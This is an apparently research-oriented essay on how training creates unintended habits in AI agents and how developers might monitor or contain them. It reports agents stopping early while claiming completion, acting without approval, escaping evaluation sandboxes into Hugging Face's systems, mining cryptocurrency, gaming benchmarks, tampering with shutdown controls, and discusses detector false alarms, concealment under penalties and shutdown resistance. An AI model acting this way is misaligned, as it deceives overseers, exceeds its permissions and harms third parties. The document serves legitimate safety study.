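Pretraining and the choice of tasks may also explain why agents stop early. Stories and reports in pretraining text build towards an ending, so a model may write one when it seems due. Training examples also have to fit within a limited window, and short ones probably outnumber long ones, so the model has had little practice at continuing. If a grader checks only part of a task, training doesn't reward the agent for doing the rest.

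| Proposed cause | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Penalty on length, time or cost | A copy trained from the same checkpoint without the penalty stops later |
| Training without compaction | The stopping point moves with the size of the window, although the job is the same |
| Many chances to stop | Requiring independent copies to agree nearly removes the problem |
| Training against loops | The agent stops sooner on a repetitive job than on an equally long and difficult varied one |
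| Story endings | The habit is just as strong before reinforcement learning |
| Short training examples | The stopping point stays at the same number of tokens whatever the window, and other errors increase there too |
| Graders that check part of the task | The agent leaves out unchecked parts even when the job is short |

Cognition's experiment comes closest to one of these tests, and it supports the context limit as the trigger in Sonnet 4.5. That explanation fits Opus 4.6 less well, because the model has a window of 1 million tokens but, in Greenblatt's experience, tends to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Practice on shorter examples could explain the gap.

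Greenblatt also found that agents mostly skipped the parts that were harder to do and harder to check, which suggests that the grading in training contributed to the behavior. Random error probably explains little of what he saw, because it should sometimes make agents far too thorough, and he saw this only when he gave Opus 4.6 a very demanding checklist.

In teams of agents, the problem can also get worse when one agent writes in the shared notes that the project is complete and later agents accept the claim. A developer could test for this by deleting such claims from the notes and seeing whether the next agent finds more to do.

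Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and he was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a later customer story, reports that Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. This fits his forecast, though the story is promotional material.

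### Agents that keep acting unasked

Agents can also do more than anyone asked. One agent running on Opus 4.6 proposed a plan and asked for approval. The user replied "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent went ahead. In its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operates a computer. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than in the previous version.

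A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation in internal testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns behind this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents continued for days after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it.

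One training history could produce both early stopping and this kind of persistence. Suppose an agent learns to keep working as long as the expected gain in score is larger than a penalty for the extra effort, and that penalty is 0.03. On a pass-or-fail task that it has not yet passed, a 5 per cent chance of success is an expected gain of 0.05, so it continues. On a vague task where more work would raise its report's score from 0.90 to 0.91, it stops. The same agent would then persist when it can see a failed check and quit when the output only has to look complete. A tester could check this by giving an agent the same job with the checker visible and then hidden.

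This rule does not explain why an agent acts without permission. Agents may do so because many training tasks have no user to answer questions, so asking gains nothing. Beam's engineers saw the reverse when training tasks that required questions led the agent to ask unnecessary ones elsewhere. Alternatively, developers may have overcorrected for early agents that gave up too easily. If so, successive models should stop early less often and take more unrequested actions.

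OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If these graders sometimes misclassify hard tasks as impossible, we can forecast that agents will, as a byproduct, begin to declare solvable tasks impossible.

### Coding agents that add instead of changing

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. When he told the agent to remove the old versions, it only partly did so.

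Another developer corrects AI-written code mostly because the models tend not to delete anything. If two functions need a block of code that sits inside a third, the agent often copies the block into both instead of moving it somewhere all three can use it.

An agent that duplicates code shows locality in the structure of a program. It works on the code in front of it and avoids changing code that other parts may depend on. A reward based on tests could produce this habit even if it doesn't measure duplication, because adding code is less likely to break a test than deleting it. Whoever later changes the duplicated code has to make the same change in every copy. Before training, a developer could measure how much the reward favors this habit by checking whether, among attempts at the same task, those that delete less code pass more often.

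Human programmers copy code for the same reason, so the habit may come from pretraining. Greenblatt suggests another cause, that training punished agents for altering tests because this is a common way to cheat. Training agents on tasks whose tests fail unless the old code is gone would show how easily they lose the habit.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, an agent built at the Chinese company Alibaba, used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency and in one instance opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The team found out when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of mining. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team then found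 from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

None of this was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. The team calls the events side effects of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The logs show that they happened during reinforcement learning, but not that the reward made them more common. To show that, the team would need to count such events at each checkpoint, including the one before reinforcement learning, and compare scores between attempts at the same task that did and did not include them. The behaviour could also have come from imitation, because ROME had earlier been trained on about 300 billion tokens of recorded work by other models.

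The incident happened in training, though LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* counts it as a case from real deployment. The paper cites it as an example of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. Scattered episodes are weak evidence of a lasting goal or a resource habit.

*Let It Flow* has better evidence about the cause of a more ordinary habit, because it tested the effect of changing one part of the training. It varied the mix of data used for SFT and found that examples of pure reasoning, with no tool use, tended to make the agent repeat tool calls unnecessarily.

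### Training episodes that end too soon

A training episode usually ends when the agent completes its task or runs out of time. If the agent broke a rule, any investigation or loss of access would come after the episode. According to one conjecture, agents therefore learn to give such consequences little weight, even when they can describe them accurately.

This is plausible because nothing that happens after an episode ends affects its reward. The simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit for the same reason.

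Some recent incidents fit the conjecture. In a cybersecurity evaluation at Anthropic, Claude reasoned that uploading a malicious package to a public software index would be a real attack if the environment were real. It concluded that the environment must be simulated, then uploaded the package to what was in fact a real index. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent noted that its actions were arguably unauthorised and then returned to its goal.

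However, models sometimes take account of what happens after a task. Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether another copy of Claude had complied with an instruction that the copy had refused. The prompt explained that a verdict of non-compliance would make such refusals less likely in future models. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong verdict 74.4 per cent of the time, but only 3.3 per cent when Anthropic reversed the effect on training. The prompt stated the consequence, so the conjecture could still hold for unstated consequences.

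The main rival explanation is that training rewarded the violations. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behavior. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. If agents only fail to think of the consequences, a reminder in the prompt should prevent most violations, but if reward taught them to break rules, many violations should continue despite the reminder. OpenAI also found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. This fits the conjecture, but the harness changes much more than what the agent knows about consequences.

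A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on episodes that continue into a realistic aftermath, and another on the same amount of unrelated forecasting. If the conjecture is right, the first copy should break fewer rules than the second on new tasks, even without a reminder.

### Habits that developers traced to their source

Developers have a better chance of finding a cause because they can examine their own training records. OpenAI believes that the message board grew out of training tasks in which agents could delegate work to one another. Agents without delegation tools occasionally found their own ways to communicate, and severe cases became more common over the training run. To confirm that the delegation tasks were the source, OpenAI would need to compare this run with one that left them out.

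The company investigated a less harmful habit in more detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. A later check found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

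OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task is the right method, but it doesn't show whether they scored higher because of the word itself or because of the livelier writing around it. Replacing "goblin" with a dull word and grading the output again would show which.

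Training unintentionally rewarded creature words in the Nerdy setting, and their use elsewhere was a byproduct. OpenAI tracked how often the model used these words over training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Training seems to have made the words more likely in general, rather than only when the prompt called for a nerdy style.

Training could then reinforce the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, and the next model can learn to overuse the same words. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

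OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause. A model trained entirely after these changes would test the explanation. However, because OpenAI made both changes at once, a drop in mentions of goblins would not show how much each contributed.

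## Using known dispositions to monitor agents

OpenAI's models mentioned goblins increasingly often over several generations before the company looked for the cause. According to OpenAI, no evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. Employees kept noticing the mentions and reporting them. Counting odd words at each checkpoint would have taken almost no effort and revealed the rise sooner, but only if someone had included "goblin" among the words to count.

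### Tracking traits during training

Soubki and colleagues propose that developers score unwanted traits alongside the reward throughout reinforcement learning, not only at the final checkpoint. One advantage is that the timing of a change can suggest its cause. If an agent starts skipping tests just after its developer adds a batch of timed tasks, the developer can go back to the previous checkpoint, train without those tasks and see whether the habit still appears. A developer who has only the finished model would have to search the whole run for the cause.

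In the hint-following experiment, the researchers saved the model after each of its 100 updates and measured the habit directly at every fifth update. The internal features they tracked in another model levelled off within about five updates, so checking every ten updates would have shown the level they reached but not the rise. Saving so often took little storage because training changed only a small add-on to the network. With a much larger model, a developer could save often at the start and after each change to the tasks or the reward, and less often at other times.

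Each check also needs enough answers. If 1 per cent of answers show a trait, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent could easily go unnoticed.

Deciding which traits to score is harder. Soubki and colleagues ranked internal features by their correlation with reward on 150 questions, then checked that the correlations had the same sign on another 150. They dropped any feature that was active in fewer than 10 per cent of answers. This threshold makes the correlations more reliable, but it also excludes rare habits, almost certainly including the use of a word like "goblin". The correlations can also change during training, so a developer would need to repeat the ranking. Traits that could do serious harm belong on the list whatever their correlation with reward.

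*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) offers a way to search for traits that nobody suspects. Its tool uses a language model to summarise each action an agent takes, leaving out details of the task. It then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights regions where actions from one group of runs are more concentrated than those from the others. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted region and decides whether they matter.

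On a coding benchmark called Commit0, the method revealed that agents were recovering deleted code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent. Across three tests, reviewers who sampled actions at random had to read 6 to 23 times as many to find the first confirmed case. These cases were all reward hacks, found by comparing different models or different tasks. Because the method doesn't use the reward, a developer could also look for byproducts by comparing an early checkpoint with a late one. Zhong and colleagues caution that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy.

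Internal measures need extra care because training can change how the network represents a trait. Soubki and colleagues froze the layers they measured. A developer who can't do that could have people label a fixed set of transcripts for the trait, then run them through every checkpoint. If a probe (a simple classifier that detects a trait from a network's internal activity) stops telling the labelled groups apart, the network has changed and the probe needs refitting. A judge that reads the model's reasoning needs similar checks, since drift in the model's language could lower the judge's scores without any change in the trait.

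### Choosing what to test before release

If a habit appears in 1 per cent of jobs, a developer needs about 300 test jobs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A budget of 3,000 long jobs therefore covers about ten such habits, if each needs its own kind of job. A forecast can help the developer choose which ten to test for. A rough forecast is enough, because the developer only needs to know which habits are likely to grow, and the Beam engineers could already predict the direction of change for misbehaviours.

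For example, a developer who trained an agent with a length penalty and graders that checked only part of the work would test the agent on long jobs with unchecked parts.

Existing benchmarks mostly give every model the same tests. The closest to a forecast-guided test is *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which puts agents under pressure. Each task offers two tools that supposedly achieve the same result. The safe tool always returns an error, and the other comes with an explicit warning about the harm it would do. The researchers then add pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a financial loss.

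All six kinds of pressure made harmful choices more common, but model families differed in which kinds affected them most. A developer could try to forecast these differences. For example, an agent trained under tight time limits should react more strongly to deadlines than a copy trained without the limits, but both should react about equally to a shortage of money. Sehwag and colleagues did not compare models in this way, so their results don't show whether such forecasts would be accurate.

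To test for a byproduct, a developer would also have to remove the pressure and see whether the agent still hurries without a deadline.

The wording of a test can also change its result. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 per cent on the benchmark's measure of harmful choices when the harmful tools had alarming names, and 59.3 per cent when they had harmless-sounding names, though the tools' functions and the warnings were identical. A developer who tested a forecast with only one set of names could easily have concluded that the forecast was wrong. Developers should also spend some of their testing budget on tests that aren't based on any forecast.

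### Identifying a model by its habits

Language models have many stable but unimportant habits, such as a favourite answer to "Name a smell". An investigator can still use these habits as a fingerprint to identify a model, without knowing which training pressure produced them.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used exactly such questions. If a model answers "petrichor" where most others say "lavender", it tends to do so again. Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. For a new set of answers, each model m gets the score

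score(m) = Σ ln[(n + 0.1)/(N + 0.1V)]

where n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how many of its answers to the question are on record, and V is roughly the number of different answers all the models gave. The model with the highest score is the best guess. Suppose V is 20, one model said "petrichor" in all six recorded answers, and another never did. The fractions are then 6.1/8 and 0.1/8, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by a factor of 61.

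Other researchers have worked from ordinary writing and from actions. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed a model a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, without giving it a list of candidates. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, examined how often coding agents follow one action with another. Claude 4, for instance, read one file straight after another in 60 per cent of its transitions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents small tasks to show whether they check their edits, how they recover from a temporary failure, and what they do when a test contradicts the instructions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of agents browsing the web.

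| Study | Evidence | Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 models | 92.5% |
| Desai and colleagues | One text, judged by Claude Fable 5.2 | Texts from 11 labs | 99.8% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 35% for the other eight labs |
| Oderinwale | Order of actions in one coding task | 10 agents | 85.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Behaviour in six coding tasks | 24 models | 91.4–98.9%, depending on the harness |
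| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Actions and timing on web pages | 14 models | 45–96%, depending on the model and website (F1 score) |

The F1 score in the last row reflects both missed and false identifications. Except for the study of texts, these figures come from tests in which the right answer was among the candidates. When Wang and colleagues also tested models missing from their records, their method correctly identified 71 to 76 per cent of samples from known models and mistook 12 to 15 per cent of samples from unknown models for those of a known model.

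Accuracy also drops when the setting changes. Adding a system prompt lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 16 percentage points. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance in another, although training on both harnesses brought the average score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Oderinwale measured about as much difference between the same model in two harnesses as between two generations of one model family in the same harness. Models can also be harder to identify when they edit human writing. A classifier in *Beyond Via* (2026) picked the correct model out of four about 60 per cent of the time when the models only polished human-written abstracts.

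Parikh's audit of a marketplace for AI models, which cost $7.20, used such identification to check whether services ran the models they claimed to. Of 96 services that claimed to run a particular open model, 92 matched the claim. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick raised suspicion because its answers were typical of a different model, Gemma 4. When asked, it identified itself as Gemma 4. Billing records helped confirm the suspicion, since the service charged for exactly the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would have used.

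### When an agent departs from its habits

A developer who knows an agent's habits can also watch for runs in which they are missing. Suppose a coding agent nearly always runs the tests before it submits its work. The habit is missing from 5 per cent of ordinary runs and from 60 per cent of runs of concern, for instance those in which an attacker has planted instructions in a file the agent read. One run in 1,000 is of concern. In 100,000 runs, the developer would see the following:

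| | Habit missing | Habit present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of concern | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Ordinary runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 runs without the habit are of concern, so there are about 83 false alarms for every real one. This is true even though the habit is 12 times as likely to be missing from a run of concern as from an ordinary run. The alarm also misses 40 of the 100 runs of concern.

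A missing habit is therefore far too weak a sign to justify treating a run as an incident, but it is more useful for deciding which runs to examine. By examining the runs where the habit is missing, about 5 per cent of the total, the developer would cover 60 per cent of those that matter. Someone with time to read only 50 transcripts would still need another way to choose among the runs missing the habit.

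A second signal can raise the probability that a flagged run is of concern if it is independent of the first. Suppose the agent also contacts an unfamiliar server in 60 per cent of runs of concern and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, whether or not it ran the tests. Both signals then appear in 36 runs of concern and about 250 ordinary runs, so the probability rises to 12.6 per cent. But requiring both signals misses 64 of the 100 runs of concern.

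Two signals can easily share a cause, and then they aren't independent. If a broken test server makes the agent skip the tests and also look for another server, the two signals will often occur together in harmless runs. If half of the ordinary runs without tests also involve an unfamiliar server, the probability rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 per cent. A developer should look for signals with different causes instead of several measures of the same behaviour.

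Real signals can be much weaker than the one in this example. Oderinwale reports that one coding agent made five or more edits in a row in 43 per cent of its attempts. It failed in 80 per cent of those attempts and in 59 per cent of the rest, so these streaks were only about 1.9 times as common in failures as in successes.

Trained detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases. They then calculated that if attackers hijacked 2 per cent of runs, only 7.6 per cent of the alarms from one of their own detectors would be correct. If attackers hijacked 1 run in 1,000, the share would fall to about 0.4 per cent. Yet the detector had scored respectably on the usual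 measure, ranking a random hijacked run above a random ordinary one 88 per cent of the time. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4 to 57.9 per cent of alarms from mainstream safety monitors came from safe runs. That share would be higher wherever unsafe runs are rarer than in its data.

The evidence becomes much stronger when a developer looks at many runs together. If the share of runs without tests rises from 5 to 10 per cent over 1,000 runs, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, because the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The cause could be a change in the model, the harness or the kind of work that users bring.

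### Changing baselines and ambiguous causes

A habit is useful as a baseline only while it lasts. In Parikh's study, the favourite answers of 14 models matched their earlier ones on 89 per cent of questions after gaps of weeks to three months, which suggests that a baseline can last while the model stays the same. It may not carry over to a new version. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

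A change in the harness can make a baseline of the agent's habits out of date. If an update makes the harness run the tests automatically, the agent may stop running them itself, and every run will then set off the alarm. The developer would have to record the agent's habits again after each such change. The accuracy of alarms also depends on the mix of runs. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless but suspicious-looking runs, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. None of the detectors they trained on one collection of runs did better than chance on another.

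Even when the signal is reliable, an investigator who finds Claude's habits in a suspicious run could be looking at either Claude or a model that learned from it. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the strongest identifiers attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. The likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Oderinwale found a similar resemblance in models' actions, where a student model was about half as far from its teacher as other pairs of models were from each other.

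A missing test run is just as ambiguous. The user may have asked for speed, the test suite may be broken, or an attacker may have taken over. Past behaviour often can't settle such questions even in principle, as Bellot and colleagues' theorem shows for agents in new conditions, so the developer has to look at the instructions, the logs and the state of the project. Normal habits don't prove that a run is safe either, since the agent ran the tests as usual in 40 of the 100 runs of concern in the example.

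### Penalising a measured trait

A developer who finds an unwanted trait during training may want to remove it as well as watch it. With the penalty that Soubki and colleagues propose, the reward becomes

r_new = r_task − λs

where s is the trait score. They did not test this. Even with a well-chosen λ, the penalty acts on the score, which may not be the same as the trait.

In the coding example, suppose the scorer gives 1 to any transcript without a test command and 0 to the rest. The agent can avoid the penalty for a score of 1 by running either the full test suite or a single trivial test. Both earn the same reward if the fix works, so the reward doesn't favor the full suite. If the reward also includes a small penalty for time, the trivial test earns more. The measured rate of skipping tests could fall to zero while the agent checks its work no better than before.

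Penalties of this kind sometimes work. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising a probe's score made language models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), which compares many such attempts, found that penalties removed misbehaviour in some cases and taught models to conceal it in others. The outcome depended partly on the detector's accuracy, the length of training and exactly what the developer penalised.

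A developer who uses such a penalty therefore needs a second measure that is not used in training and works differently from the first. For the coding agent, the developer could run the full test suite on a sample of its finished work. If the penalised score improves but the agent's fixes fail those tests as often as before, the penalty has probably not changed the trait itself.

Removing whatever produced the trait may be safer. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the reward that favoured the goblins, and a developer whose agent stops early could loosen the length penalty or add longer tasks. The trait score then stays out of the reward, so the developer can still use it to check whether the change worked.

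## Using known dispositions to contain agents

A developer who finds that an agent avoids slow tools might leave the habit alone, because it could also make harmful behavior less likely. The most worrying things an agent might do tend to be slow, far-reaching and resource-intensive. To copy itself onto outside servers, for example, an agent has to find machines it can get into, move very large files and keep the copies running, none of which helps with its current task. An agent that avoids delays, prefers to work locally and uses resources sparingly would have less reason to start. The developer wouldn't need to foresee the particular plan, since these habits would make any long, distant or resource-intensive plan less attractive.

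### Patience and shutdown

The best theoretical support for this argument comes from work on whether agents would let people switch them off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that among agents with consistent and complete preferences, the more patient ones will sacrifice more to control whether they are shut down.

In one of his examples, an agent tries to discover facts. It can find 50 facts now and be shut down at the next step, or spend this step preventing the shutdown and find 101 facts at the next step. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts later to 50 now will prevent the shutdown. With a discount factor γ of 0.4, the later facts are worth 0.4 × 101, or about 40, so the agent takes its 50 facts and lets the shutdown happen. But if it could find 1,010 facts by staying on, they would be worth 404, and even this impatient agent would prevent the shutdown.

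Thornley doesn't recommend impatience as a safeguard. Trying to prevent a shutdown takes time, energy and computation, but he concludes that this often wouldn't deter an agent patient enough to be useful, and that less patient agents are generally less useful. An agent with no patience would consider only its next action and would seem to us to be flailing. His theorem also covers agents that prefer to be shut down, which will make sacrifices to bring that about. A strong tendency to stop could therefore cause problems too, for instance if an agent crashed a job to get out of it.

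Impatience also doesn't give an agent a reason to shut down when it can stay on without giving anything up. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) works through an example in which an agent can move to a room on the right, move to a room on the left, or shut down, which leaves it with no further options. Across most ways of assigning rewards, moving to either room is at least as likely to be the best choice as shutting down, and this holds at every discount rate. For a very impatient agent, though, the three choices may be about equally likely to be best. This is compatible with Thornley's theorem, which is about how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown, because here the agent gives up nothing.

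*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted optimal policies may gather short-term power, whereas far-sighted ones gather long-term power. For example, an impatient coding agent might have no use for a server it could control next year, but still take an administrator's password that would help within the next few commands.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, that connects patience with resistance to shutdown. It concerns reward functions that make shutting down the best choice in some new situation. For any such function, if the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best for an agent that discounts the future little enough. If all reward functions that fit the training data are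 equally likely, and there are many states to return to, a patient agent will probably resist shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. His objection weakens the case for making agents impatient as well as the case for alarm, because a patient agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests doesn't need to be made impatient.

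### How much restraint a time charge provides

We can estimate how strongly latency aversion would restrain an agent. The earlier calculation used a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.005 per second. Suppose an agent keeps this aversion after training, and using another team's account would take 18 seconds longer than the approved route. The agent would then use that account only if it raised the chance of success by more than 9 percentage points. If the approved route works 95 per cent of the time, the account can add at most 5 points, so the agent would not use it.

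If the approved route breaks, the other account is worth using if its chance of working is above 9 per cent. If the other account is certain to work, the agent will accept a delay of up to 200 seconds, because 200 × 0.005 = 1. The aversion restrains the agent only while the agent has little to gain from breaking the rule.

An aversion to delay can also lead the agent to break rules, because breaking a rule is often quicker than following it. An agent can disable a control in seconds, while a person may take hours to approve a request. If the forbidden route is 18 seconds faster, an agent with this aversion will choose it even when it is up to 9 percentage points less likely to work.

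No one appears to have published an experiment that tests this idea directly by giving agents different degrees of latency aversion or locality and measuring whether the agents spread less or make shorter plans.

The closest evidence comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline, and it could either request more quota through the official channel or submit the job under a higher-privilege account that wasn't assigned to it. In another, it had to finish some analyses before its virtual machine was switched off, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

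Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried each version three times, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent, counting two versions in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, the agents took it in 33 more of the 210 runs than in the standard version, a rise of 15.7 percentage points.

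This rise fits the threshold calculation, since a blocked route maximizes the gain from the shortcut. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. That fits too, because an agent that can finish the job honestly gains little from a shortcut, however important the job is. But the agents may have tried the shortcut simply because everything else had failed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not vary how long the shortcut took, so we can't tell from their results whether a delay would have deterred the agents.

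A developer could find out by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with a time charge and one without. The developer would then give both copies the blocked tasks without the charge, offering a shortcut that takes ten seconds in some runs and ten minutes in others. If latency aversion contains agents, the copy trained with the charge should take the slow shortcut less often than the other. Runs with the fast shortcut would show whether the same aversion makes violations more common when they save time.

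### Costs that training never charged

A disposition to save one resource may not extend to others. An agent that lost reward for every token it wrote has had no practice at saving electricity, storage or other people's money. It can write one short command that starts a program that runs for a week. If it doesn't have to wait for the program to finish, latency aversion gives it no reason to avoid starting it.

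Spreading to other machines is similar, because once an agent has started a copy of itself elsewhere, the copy does the waiting and uses the tokens. An agent that tends to avoid long tasks might be more inclined to delegate them. The developer would need to know whether training penalized the agent for its helpers' work as well as its own.

Locality has the same weakness, because what counts as near depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent may avoid editing a file three folders away because it would first have to search for it, but it can reach a server on another continent with one command if the address is already in its notes. Physical distance never made a task harder for the agent in training, so we have no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

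### Whether agents that tire are safer

When Greenblatt described on a forum how deployed agents tend to stop early, one reader replied that the habit probably makes people safer on balance, so developers shouldn't rush to train it out. The reader argued that, all else being equal, something that gets tired is less dangerous than something that doesn't. The reader also saw the habit as a hopeful sign that training might more naturally produce agents that settle for a good enough result than agents that pursue the best possible one.

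Greenblatt disagreed that the habit makes people safer, though he didn't think it added much risk by itself. He saw it mainly as evidence of poor training incentives, which could have worse effects elsewhere. He also thought the habit probably does slightly more harm to work that is hard to check, and he tentatively considered it slightly bad overall to get less out of current models than they can do.

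The reader's claim is hard to dispute if all else is equal, but that is rarely the case. In Greenblatt's cases, the agents stopped early but reported that they had finished. If such an agent is looking for security flaws or checking another agent's work, people may rely on an inspection it never finished.

It is also doubtful that an agent that gives up on its assigned work would give up on a harmful plan. Greenblatt saw early stopping most often in large, difficult tasks, but also when an agent was improving a number it could easily check, especially after a period of little progress. A harmful plan may be large and difficult too, but steady signs of progress, such as a successful login or a received file, could keep the agent going. In the Hugging Face incident, many of OpenAI's agents kept going for days, though they were different models from the ones Greenblatt used.

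Greenblatt raised the possibility that agents will come to seek shutdown in some settings and avoid it in others, depending on whether further work seems worthwhile. If so, a developer who tests only whether an agent will stop a tedious job would learn little about whether it will stop one that is going well.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

A developer could also give the agent what it wants, rather than rely on a disposition to make misbehaviour unattractive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, as long as the agent isn't caught behaving dangerously. The main candidate is an agent that wants a high score on its current task and doesn't care what happens to the deployed model. The developer can give it that score, or even use the score to compute a training update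 on a copy that nobody will use.

The proposal compares such preferences to hunger. People evolved to care about food, and a hungry person can still be a good one. But most people would lie or steal if they could not eat otherwise, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly. Redwood Research also considers a hungry dog, which works hard for a trainer who controls the food. If the dog is out of sight or finds a spilled bag of food, hunger makes it less obedient. A reward-seeking agent doing research that people can't check is like the dog out of sight, because it may be able to get its score without doing the work properly.

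To find out what would satisfy an agent, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task like those the agent will do in deployment.
2. Decide on a neutral outcome for an agent that is caught misbehaving, such as no payment.
3. Choose a fraction, say 0.99, for how nearly to satisfy the agent.
4. Look for a payment that the agent finds about as good, when guaranteed, as a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of the neutral outcome.
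5. Repeat this with other tasks, since the right payment may differ between, say, coding and conversation.

During deployment, the agent receives the payment as long as it appears to cooperate, and may also receive a small bonus for good work. The developer has to keep these promises during the experiments too, or the agent will have no reason to believe later ones.

The fraction determines when the agent would still rebel. Let the neutral outcome be worth 0 to the agent and the best cheap thing 1, so that the payment is worth 0.99. Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that the developer will pay, and p the probability that a rebellion would succeed. Cooperation is then worth 0.99q and rebellion is worth p, so the agent rebels only if

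p > 0.99q

An agent that fully trusts the developer to pay needs to be more than 99 per cent sure of success before rebelling. If it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the developer will pay, being about 59 per cent sure is enough. Trust therefore matters as much as the size of the payment. Language models have good reason to be wary, because their developers can change what they believe. The condition also uses the agent's own estimate of p, so an overconfident agent might rebel when its real chances are poor. The experiments may not reveal such overconfidence, because they tell the agent the odds of the lottery, whereas in a rebellion it would have to estimate the odds itself.

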